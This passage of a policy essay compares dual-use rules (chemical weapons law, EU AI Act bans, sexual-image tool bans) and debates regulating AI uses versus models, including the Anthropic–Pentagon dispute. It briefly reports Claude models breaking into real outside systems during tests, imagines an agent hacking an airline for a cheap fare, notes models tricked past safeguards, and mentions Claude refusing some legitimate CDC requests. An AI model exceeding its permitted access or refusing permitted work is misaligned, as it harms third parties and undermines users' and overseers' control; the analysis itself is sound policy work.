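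To avoid liability under section 1201, a maker has to build a product that doesn't bypass the lock and whose main purpose is something other than bypassing it. For example, it can sell a recorder that captures whatever appears on the screen, because the law does not generally require makers of electronics to respond to any particular lock. The claimant mostly needs to prove how the product works, which an expert can do by examining it. This is usually easier than proving what a company intended.

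The law also creates the reverse of the FDA's problem, because the regulator can permit a use but not the tool that most people would need for it. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain users from the separate ban on breaking locks, and has done so for farmers who repair their own tractors, but cannot exempt the sale of tools. A farmer may therefore lawfully break the lock on his tractor's software, but a company that sells him a program for doing it risks a lawsuit.

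A "primarily designed" rule could work for narrow AI tools, and the EU's recent ban on systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent takes a similar approach. Such a rule would have little effect on a general-purpose model, because its developer can truthfully describe the dangerous ability as a by-product of training the model for other uses.

### Purpose, type and quantity

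The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, could not simply ban dangerous substances, because some also have acceptable uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use large amounts of it to make plastics. The mustard agent chlormethine is also a cancer drug.

The treaty solves this by defining chemical weapons partly by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless it is "intended for purposes not prohibited" and the "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, although the treaty bans its use as a method of warfare. The treaty also bans shells and other devices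 "specifically designed" to kill or injure with toxic chemicals, and makes no exemption for peaceful purposes.

An owner's purpose is hard to observe, so the quantity held often serves as evidence of it. A course of chlormethine has traditionally been about 0.4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 28 milligrams for a patient weighing 70 kilograms. A hospital with one gram has enough for about 35 patients, which is a plausible medical supply. A hospital with 100 kilograms would have enough for more than three million patients, which medical use could not explain, so inspectors would not need to find a written plan for an attack.

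A company may keep a chemical for a permitted purpose, but only as much as that purpose requires, and it must be ready to prove both. Member states must declare factories that make listed chemicals above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect those factories. The rules are strictest for the most dangerous listed chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total for permitted purposes.

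The definition also covers ordinary chemicals that are not on the list, such as chlorine, which cities use to clean drinking water. In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Under the definition, chlorine is a weapon when someone intends to use it this way. A ban on named substances would have missed it unless chlorine was named, and banning chlorine would have left cities without a cheap way to make water safe.

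A definition this broad can cover too much. US federal prosecutors used the law that implements the treaty against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had spread irritating chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The definition literally covered Bond's conduct because her purpose was not peaceful. The Supreme Court threw out her conviction in 2014 because it did not believe Congress had meant a law about chemical warfare to "reach into the kitchen cupboard."

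The purpose test is easy to apply to AI models, but the quantity test is not. A student and a criminal each need only one copy of an open-weight model, and their copies are identical, so an inspector who found one would learn nothing about its owner's plans. A company that hosts a model can see how many questions an account asks and how detailed they are, which is closer to a quantity. One question about how nerve agents affect the body is normal for a medical student, but fifty about making and storing them would be hard to explain.

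## AI systems and practices banned by law

In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights asked governments to ban AI applications that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law". This wording is much like the first tier of the autonomous weapons text and, read literally, is the no-lawful-use test. The same recommendation asked governments to halt the sale and use of other AI systems that carry a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards are in place, which is a temporary version of the no-adequate-safeguard test. The halt would cover many more systems than the ban, because almost any surveillance tool has some lawful use.

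The UN General Assembly used similar words in resolution 78/265, which it adopted without a vote in March 2024. It called on member states to refrain from using, or stop using, AI systems that are "impossible to operate" in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Neither document is legally binding, because the High Commissioner can only advise governments and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The resolution carries more political weight, but its sentence on unlawful systems mentions only their use, so a government could comply with it while its companies exported them.

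The binding rules are in treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. As the High Commissioner explains, a state may interfere with privacy only if the law allows it and the measure serves a legitimate purpose, is necessary and proportionate, and is the least intrusive option. Judges apply these conditions to particular measures, so few systems will fail them in every possible use. Police who scan faces at a railway station to find a kidnapped child might meet the conditions, while police who use the same cameras to scan faces at a demonstration might not. The High Commissioner's examples of what to ban are government scoring of citizens on their social behaviour and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds.

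In 2020 a Dutch court in The Hague applied these conditions to software when it stopped a system that searched for welfare fraud by combining records on work, housing, benefits and health insurance. The authorities had aimed the system at low-income and minority neighbourhoods. The judges objected mainly that the legislation behind it gave people too little insight into how it worked and too few safeguards, so they might have allowed it under a better law.

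The Covenant binds governments, not companies, so if a country wants to stop a company from selling a system, its parliament has to pass a law.

### The EU's list of banned practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the best-known law of this kind. Its first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on enforcing them since 2 August 2026. Two more bans, on sexual images, followed in December 2026. The table sorts all ten by what triggers them. "Selling" here stands for two legal terms, placing a system on the market and putting it into service, which also cover systems a company gives away or builds for itself.

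| Banned practice | Trigger | Acts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques | Aim or effect, plus likely significant harm | Selling and using |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Aim or effect, plus likely significant harm | Selling and using |
| Scoring people on social behaviour or personal traits | Effect: unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Selling and using |
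| Predicting crimes from a person's profile alone | Purpose and method | Selling and using |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Design | Selling and using |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Place of use | Selling and using |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Purpose | Selling and using |
| Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Place and purpose | Using only |
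| Making realistic sexual images of people without consent | Purpose, or design without safeguards | Selling and using |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Purpose, or design without safeguards | Selling and using |

What an authority has to prove depends on what triggers the ban. The ban on scraping faces is the easiest to check, because an inspector can see from the software whether it collects every face it finds. The manipulation ban is much harder to check. Suppose a bank's chatbot detects that a customer is confused and deceives him into taking a loan that ruins him. The authority doesn't need to show that the bank intended this, but it must show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique, that the technique seriously impaired his judgement, that he would otherwise have refused the loan, and that significant harm was likely.

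A ban that depends on a system's method can also be weak. The crime prediction ban covers systems that rely solely on a person's profile or personality traits, and it exempts tools that help officers assess facts directly linked to a crime. A supplier could add one such fact to the software and argue that the ban no longer applies. The authority would then have to find out whether the added fact makes any real difference to the predictions.

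The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the practices in Article 5 as ones that violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". The phrase fits some of the practices better than the systems used for them, since software that infers emotions is illegal in an office but legal in a shop. Authorities applying Article 5 do not have to ask whether a system has any lawful use, because the legislators settled that question in advance by naming practices, as diplomats did with blinding lasers. This makes the bans easier to apply, but they do not cover anything that is not on the list.

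Adding to the list requires new legislation. The Commission considers an addition only if a new practice undermines EU values or rights and other EU law leaves a gap. In a 2025 consultation, most member states present saw no need for changes. One suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other laws covered the risk well enough but marked it for further monitoring. A ban based on a system's intended purpose would miss a general-purpose model that writes malware.

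### Live facial recognition by police

The rule on live identification is the only one of the ten that covers use alone. A company may sell the cameras and software to a police force. Officers may then use them in public places for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
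- locating suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Each use needs approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency the police can begin first and apply within 24 hours, but if approval is refused they must stop and delete the data. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them, and this kind of policing is completely banned in the others.

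This is a use restriction, although it appears in a list of prohibitions. It does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act allows under other conditions. A search of yesterday's recordings can also reveal who attended a demonstration, so the difference matters less than it might seem.

### Whether conditions are enough

Some critics reject conditions altogether. Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, has argued that the public should be able to refuse biometric surveillance in public spaces outright because it is too harmful. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on recognising people automatically in public places. The High Commissioner asked only for a moratorium until authorities could show that the technology complied with privacy standards and had no significant problems with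 accuracy or discrimination.

Accuracy is the easier objection to answer. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on a watchlist. If the system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, officers will receive about 109 alerts, 100 of them wrong. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000, they will receive about 19 alerts, ten of them wrong. These figures are invented, but they show how better software and a short watchlist could reduce the number of innocent people officers stop.

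The privacy objection would remain even if the software never made a mistake. The system has to scan everyone to find the ten, and it could identify people attending a protest or visiting a clinic just as accurately. The High Commissioner warned that remote recognition undermines people's ability "to go about their lives unobserved". Defenders can reply that police could, within seconds, delete the scans of anyone not on the list, and that officers have always been free to stand in a street looking for a suspect.

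Courts have mostly agreed with defenders of facial recognition that the technology is not unlawful in itself. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use facial recognition cameras, but the court accepted that the police's use of the cameras had been proportionate. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find a peaceful protester who had travelled on the Moscow metro, but it did not hold that the technology was unlawful everywhere.

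The critics' stronger argument is about what happens later. Once a city has cameras that can recognise faces, a new government can widen the watchlist with a short amendment. The Lebanese case against landmines rested on a similar worry that precautions do not last. Judicial approval is a real safeguard where judges are independent, but the countries that most need it are likely to have lost that independence. A ban on selling the systems would protect against this better than a restriction on use, but the AI Act does not ban their sale.

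Emotion recognition raises a different problem, because it may not work. The High Commissioner found that inferring emotions from faces lacks a solid scientific basis, that the link between expressions and feelings is weak, and that expressions vary across cultures. If she is right, emotion recognition fails the human rights test, because a measure that cannot achieve its purpose cannot be necessary. A police force could not make it lawful by requiring a judge's approval or shortening the list of targets.

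Defenders of emotion recognition can say that the scientific objection applies only to today's products, since a future system might read emotions well from voice, heart rate and context. But such a system would make the privacy objection stronger, because a manager could use it to learn that an employee dislikes him, which most employees would want to keep to themselves.

The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education is hard to explain by the science alone, because it exempts medical and safety uses, and a system that misreads faces in an office will also misread them in a hospital. The Act's preamble cites both poor reliability and the imbalance of power in these settings. The second reason fits the ban better, because employees and pupils can seldom refuse. Most other uses remain legal under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including use in police interviews, which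 was among the High Commissioner's main concerns.

### Tools that make sexual images

The EU added its last two bans after AI tools that "undress" people in photographs had spread widely. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament approved the law containing the bans by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law dates from 8 July 2026, and the bans have applied since 2 December.

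The ban on systems intended to produce forbidden material does not cover a general image generator, because it has other purposes, but the ban on systems with inadequate safeguards can. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the second ban applies only if the forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the safeguards are too weak to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report.

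Suppose testers ask three image generators to undress a person in a photograph, 1,000 times each. The first has no filter and does so 900 times. It is banned, no matter how many harmless pictures its other users make. The second almost always refuses, and its supplier blocks new workarounds as users report them. It probably complies with the regulation, because the preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The third refuses every time, but its developer has published the parameters, so a technically skilled user can retrain it on nude photographs. Retraining is probably a significant modification, in which case the developer is not responsible for the result.

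A harder case is an open-weight system whose only protection is a separate filter that anyone can switch off by deleting one line of code. It is unclear from the wording whether deleting that line counts as significant. It is trivial for a programmer, so the better reading is probably that it does not count, and that the supplier should have built some of the protection into the model itself. This is technically possible because a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce sexual images of children, as Schwab and colleagues point out. Under the preamble, regulators should consider how a supplier releases its system, including open-source releases, when they decide which corrective measures are reasonable.

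A regulator judging the safeguards therefore compares them with what other suppliers achieve, much as an American court looks for a reasonable alternative design. This is less strict than the pure no-adequate-safeguard test, because a supplier that uses the best available filters might satisfy the rule even if they still let through thousands of images a year. But the standard rises as the technology improves, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may be inadequate by 2028.

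The ban does not cover cartoons, medical images such as mammograms, or edits that only brighten an existing picture. Adults may also consent to intimate images of themselves, but a supplier that builds a system for this purpose needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

### The British and Texan versions

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it a crime to build, modify, possess or supply a tool meant for producing child sexual abuse images. The tool can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a file of model parameters. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but in August the government's legislation website still listed this offence as not in force.

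A general image model with weak safeguards would probably fall outside this offence, because it wasn't made to create such images. Someone who retrains the model for that purpose has adapted it and commits the offence, as does anyone who knowingly keeps a copy of the retrained model. The UK rule is stricter than the EU's on people who possess these tools but more lenient on careless companies.

The same Act makes it an offence to create or distribute tools for "nudifying" adults, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. British law also restricts how such tools are used. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* explains that a 2025 act made it a crime to create an intimate image of another person without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Ministers brought that offence into force only in early 2026, prompted by the public reaction to sexualised pictures made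 with Grok, the AI tool on X.

The bans in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, depend on intent. The Act forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. It also forbids developing or deploying a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results for different groups do not by themselves prove an intent to discriminate.

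The supplier of the image generator with no filter, which complied with 900 of 1,000 requests, breaks the EU rule because the output is foreseeable and nothing prevents it. But in Texas, the supplier can truthfully say that it meant to sell a picture editor. Even an app built to undress people might escape the Texas provision if its maker added a feature for trying on hats, though a court could well treat that feature as a pretence.

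There is a reasonable argument for basing the ban on intent, as Texas does. A developer can control its own aims more easily than the behaviour of millions of strangers, and under the Texas law it isn't liable merely because someone else misuses its system. Small companies can also follow an intent rule without a testing laboratory. The drawback is that carelessness goes unpunished. A company that never tests its image generator has a better defence in Texas than in the EU, where it is legally expected to foresee misuse. Texas also gives the accused 60 days to fix a violation before the state attorney general can sue, and victims cannot sue under the Act themselves.

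These differences all concern systems with mixed purposes. A website that exists only to create fake nude images of people should break all three laws once they are in force, but a law helps only if someone can enforce it against the operator. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten leading sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban began to apply. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The only one that appeared offline was governed by Estonian law.

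One day is too short to judge the ban. The maximum fine, €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, could deter a business with offices and bank accounts in Europe, but an anonymous operator elsewhere has less to fear. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information on how they prevent the spread of these tools.

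## The argument for regulating uses instead of models

The EU's list of banned practices applies to AI systems, and the general-purpose models inside them can stay on the market. Some scholars and investors think lawmakers should regulate what people do with such models and mostly leave the models themselves alone. The argument has four premises:

1. The harm an AI model does depends on where and how people use it, so a regulator cannot judge it from the model.
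2. A single rule for a model with thousands of uses will be too shallow to prevent the harm in any of them.
3. Existing law already forbids the harmful conduct, whatever tool the offender uses.
4. Models spread too easily for a ban on one to work.

If all four are true, rules about models cost a lot and prevent little.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful defence of the first two premises, while accepting exceptions. Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica defends the first and third in a 2026 Fortune article, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. He is co-founder and executive chairman of the AI companies Databricks, Anyscale and Arena, which could benefit from lighter rules on models. Arena ranks AI models by how people rate them, so it might also gain from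 the continuous evaluation he recommends.

### Harm depends on context

Older AI systems usually did one job, which made them fairly easy to test. A bank can test a program that predicts which borrowers will repay by running it on past customers' records that were kept out of the training data and counting the correct predictions. Anyone else with the same records should get the same count. Wang and colleagues point out that general-purpose models have no single job to test. Evaluators ask them questions that test broad abilities such as reasoning, but the scores are a poor guide to how well a model will draft a contract or sort loan applications. The company that deploys a model may also change the model's behaviour with further training or new instructions.

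Stoica adds that a tester would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools invented after the test. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, according to *How should AI be regulated?*. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and it makes more sense to regulate those products than the motor.

However, unlike a motor, a model might tell its user how to build the bomb. If a model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, every product built on it would have that ability too, as Schwab and colleagues stress. Testers can check for the ability without knowing whether people will use the model through a chat assistant or a programming tool.

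Supporters of use regulation can reply that knowledge alone harms nobody, because a novice still needs a laboratory and materials, which governments can control. They are right that most everyday harms, such as unfair hiring or bad legal advice, depend on context. But a few abilities would be alarming in almost any setting. Weak tests are also a poor reason for leaving models unregulated, because a regulator who cannot predict what a model will do has no more reason to trust it than to ban it.

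### One rule for thousands of uses

A rule for a whole model has to ignore the details that make each use risky. Wang and colleagues call such a rule "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A model that writes children's stories raises questions about suitable content, while the same model might leak a client's secrets when a lawyer uses it or introduce security flaws when a programmer does. These uses share only technical features, such as the amount of computing used in training. A law based on a computing threshold could miss a bot that spreads false news but took little computing to train, and could cover a harmless climate model.

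Companies can also get around a technical rule by changing their methods. The EU's law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the law covers.

But a shallow rule can be enough for a narrow purpose. If lawmakers want developers to protect their models from theft, they can require locks and access controls without knowing how the models will be used. Use rules can also be broad. Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional points to the argument that regulating only by use or risk "often results in a far broader regulatory scope". A law on AI in hiring would cover every employer who asks a chatbot to read applications, whereas a law on the most capable models would cover a few large developers.

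Wang and colleagues would answer that the few developers don't decide how to treat a job applicant. They also want specialists to handle each problem, since copyright lawyers and biosecurity experts have different rules and different attitudes to risk. This is a good reason to regulate uses, but it doesn't show that a country shouldn't also regulate models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) prefer to regulate large developers as companies. They support this by comparing these developers to banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. Their approach needs no list of uses, but lawmakers still have to decide which developers count as large.

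### Whether existing law is enough

Perault (2025) points out in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that no single law regulates how companies build computers, but the law punishes people who use them to commit crimes. His article appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Older laws already cover some uses of AI. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which governs how AI tools handle patients' data even though Congress passed it long before hospitals used such tools widely.

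Stoica makes a similar argument by comparing AI with people. Everyone is capable of crime, but governments punish criminal acts rather than locking everyone up as a precaution. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because imprisoning an innocent person is a serious injustice, while keeping a product off the market mainly harms the people who would have used it. Societies also restrict people in advance, for example by requiring doctors to have a licence before they treat anyone. Stoica accepts "baseline qualifications" for people doing dangerous work and baseline testing of AI before release. He therefore differs from many supporters of model rules mainly over how much weight those tests should carry.

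Existing law also has gaps. Britain had to create a new offence before it could prosecute people for making fake intimate images of others. Supporters of use regulation can accept this and ask parliaments to forbid new kinds of harmful conduct without regulating models. Their argument needs only a weaker version of the third premise, that the law *could* forbid the conduct.

Deciding who should pay is harder when several companies contributed to the harm. Suppose a hospital buys an app from a start-up that retrained a large developer's model, and the app recommends a fatal dose. In American product liability, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, if combining it with the rest makes it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in combining them. Wang and colleagues explain that retraining changes the component, so nobody can easily separate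 the developer's part of the app from the start-up's. The law may forbid selling a dangerous app, but the patient's family might still spend years in court finding out which company is responsible.

### How easily models spread

A developer who trains a model in one country can sell access to it in another within minutes, and anyone in the world can download an open-weight model. Supporters of use regulation conclude that a ban in one country would deprive its own people of a model that everyone else could still use. Stoica also warns that if American rules slow innovation while other countries move faster, those countries will take the lead in AI and no one will be safer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay that Ng draws on, doubt that making developers build safer models would stop serious criminals, because people can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

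These are good arguments against banning a model after its developer has published it. Before then, one company holds the parameters, and a government can enforce a ban against that company. Wang and colleagues also note that the market is concentrated because few companies can afford the data and computing that large models require.

Easy copying is also a problem for use regulation, because nobody can monitor what people do with downloaded copies. A developer's decision whether to publish a model is therefore more important than premise 4 implies.

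### Intended purpose in the AI Act

Another objection is that no regulator can list every use in advance. The EU ran into this problem while drafting the AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal put its main duties on high-risk systems. These were either safety parts in products such as machinery or systems whose *intended purpose*, the use their supplier declares, was on a list that included selecting job applicants and grading exams. Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier would have to show that it was accurate and robust enough for that purpose and that its training data were suitable.

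This works well for software sold to rank job applicants but badly for a chatbot, whose supplier can truthfully say that it has no particular purpose. A manager could paste 200 applications into the chatbot and ask for the ten best candidates, even though nobody had tested it for that use.

EU governments had noticed the problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The position they agreed the following week would have applied an adapted form of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. A supplier could have avoided this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for developers of "foundation models" (large general-purpose models), whatever their customers used them for.

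France, Germany and Italy resisted that November, when the negotiations were nearly over. They argued in a joint paper that the risks came from applications of AI, not from the technology itself, which is close to premise 1. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. France and Germany were home to two young companies building such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

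If the law applied only to applications, the burden would fall on companies even smaller than the small developers the three governments were reasonably worried about. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or repair the model, and it depends on information that only the developer has.

The December 2023 agreement kept the rules based on intended purpose and added duties for models. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to the companies that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the kind of technical threshold Wang and colleagues criticise.

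The manager with 200 applications is still a difficult case. Under the final Act, a company that changes a system's purpose can become its supplier in law, so the manager's employer could owe duties written for software makers. Few employers will realise that pasting text into a chatbot can have this effect.

### People beyond reach and harms beyond repair

Punishment deters people who expect to be caught and who care about the penalty. Let d be the chance of being caught, P the cost of the punishment and G the gain from breaking the rule. A person who considers only these costs and benefits will obey if

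dP > G.

Suppose an employer would save €20,000 by using an unlawful hiring tool and faces a 5 percent chance of a €1 million fine. The expected fine is €50,000, so the employer obeys. For a fraudster in a country whose police don't cooperate with foreign investigators, the chance of being punished is close to zero, and raising the fine makes almost no difference. A terrorist who expects to die in the attack has little reason to fear the penalty.

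Deterrence matters less if a court can repair the damage afterwards. A rejected job applicant can receive compensation, but no court can undo a pandemic. Wang and colleagues therefore allow lawmakers to regulate the technology directly, as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Rules on conduct are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
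- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Nuclear safety is one of their examples, because contamination lasts too long for governments to wait for an accident and then punish someone. Another is a filter that stops image generators from making sexual pictures of real people. A fake picture takes seconds to make and can spread faster than anyone can remove it.

The second condition, evidence that the harm is plausible, is hard to apply to disasters that have never happened. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little or no historical data on catastrophic risks. The most useful evidence may therefore come from testing what a model can do, which they think regulators rely on too much.

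They also recommend looking at every step between a bad intention and the harm. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a biological weapon. One in ten works out a method, one in a hundred of those obtains the materials, and one in ten of those succeeds. The expected number of attacks is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1.

Now suppose an AI model helps half of the 1,000 work out a method. The expected number rises to 0.5. A government could bring it back to 0.1 without restricting the model, by making the materials five times harder to obtain. Screening orders for genetic material and licensing researchers would help. But if the model also finds a method that needs only ordinary supplies, which one in five people can get, the expected number becomes 10 and controls on the rare materials no longer help.

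These figures are invented, but the example raises a question that could decide the argument. Wang and colleagues think the physical barriers will probably hold even if AI makes biological knowledge easier to obtain, but they list substitution with ordinary materials as one way the barriers could fail. If substitution worked, the case for controlling the model itself would be much stronger.

### Agents that act in ways no user chose

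A use restriction assumes that a person chooses the use. This is less true of an AI *agent*, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, often without asking for approval at each step. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case between Anthropic and the US government, notes that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them. The risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models breaking into real outside systems during tests that should have been simulations.

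Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a cheap flight, and it breaks into an airline's booking system to get the staff price. The break-in is illegal, but she didn't ask for it and may never find out. Punishing her would do little to prevent the next case, because her instructions were harmless and a more careful user might have written the same ones. The airline could sue the company that supplied the agent, giving that company a reason to change the agent's design or monitor what it does.

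Stoica's proposal deals with this better than a plain list of forbidden uses would. He wants independent assessors to keep checking AI systems after release, investigators to examine incidents, and duties that increase with a system's autonomy. He also says that anything illegal for a human to do must remain illegal when AI does it. Courts would still have to decide which human or company is responsible. Many of the duties would have to fall on an agent's suppliers, since they can change how it behaves, and the resulting rules would look much like product regulation.

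### Terms of use as private restrictions

AI companies also restrict uses themselves. Customers normally have to accept a usage policy that forbids certain purposes before they can use a model. A company can write such a policy without waiting for legislation and update it when it discovers a new kind of misuse. But the policy binds only the company's customers, and a customer who dislikes it can go to a competitor.

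How well the policy works depends on whether the company can see how customers use the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the ordinary version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic cannot monitor these customers' use directly or enforce the policy by technical means, so it has to rely on them to follow it.

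Safeguards that do intervene can also stop the wrong people. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. An agency that studies dangerous diseases will naturally ask questions that would look suspicious from an unknown customer. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to give it suitable access.

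### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude Gov's policy allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

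Anthropic had different reasons for the two restrictions. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be, so a better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address." A better model would increase this concern because it could monitor more people.

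The second argument contradicts premise 3. An "any lawful use" clause protects people only as well as the law does, so it offers little protection where the law is out of date. The first restriction also goes beyond the law, since the Pentagon's manual says no rule specifically prohibits autonomous weapons.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

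Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that defence contractors could not do business with it. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon switched to other suppliers.

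The best argument for the Pentagon is that an elected government, not a software company, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of technology that missions depend on. A commander might reasonably worry that a contract dispute would interrupt an operation.

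That is a good reason to buy a different model, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, but it is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. The government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising official views on AI, denied it a fair procedure and misused the first law. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

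On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's use of the second law. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that openly enforces its own restrictions is not a supply chain risk under that law. Lin's ruling under the other law was still in effect that day.

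The majority's reasoning makes it risky for a supplier to impose a use restriction on the military, even openly and in a contract. Vincent (2026) reports in DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of former officials warned the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

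Congress may settle part of the question first. By July, next year's defence appropriation bill contained a provision that would stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The provision would not require the Pentagon to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes.

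## How developers decide whether to release a model

Before any customer accepts a usage policy or any court hears a case, the developer decides whether to open a model to everyone, offer it to a few organisations or keep it inside the company. Most large developers have written rules for this choice, usually called *frontier safety frameworks*. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy.

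### From a dangerous ability to a decision

Developers' frameworks for release decisions mostly follow the same steps. A developer names an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for that ability and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards. It then releases the model, limits who can use it or withholds it.

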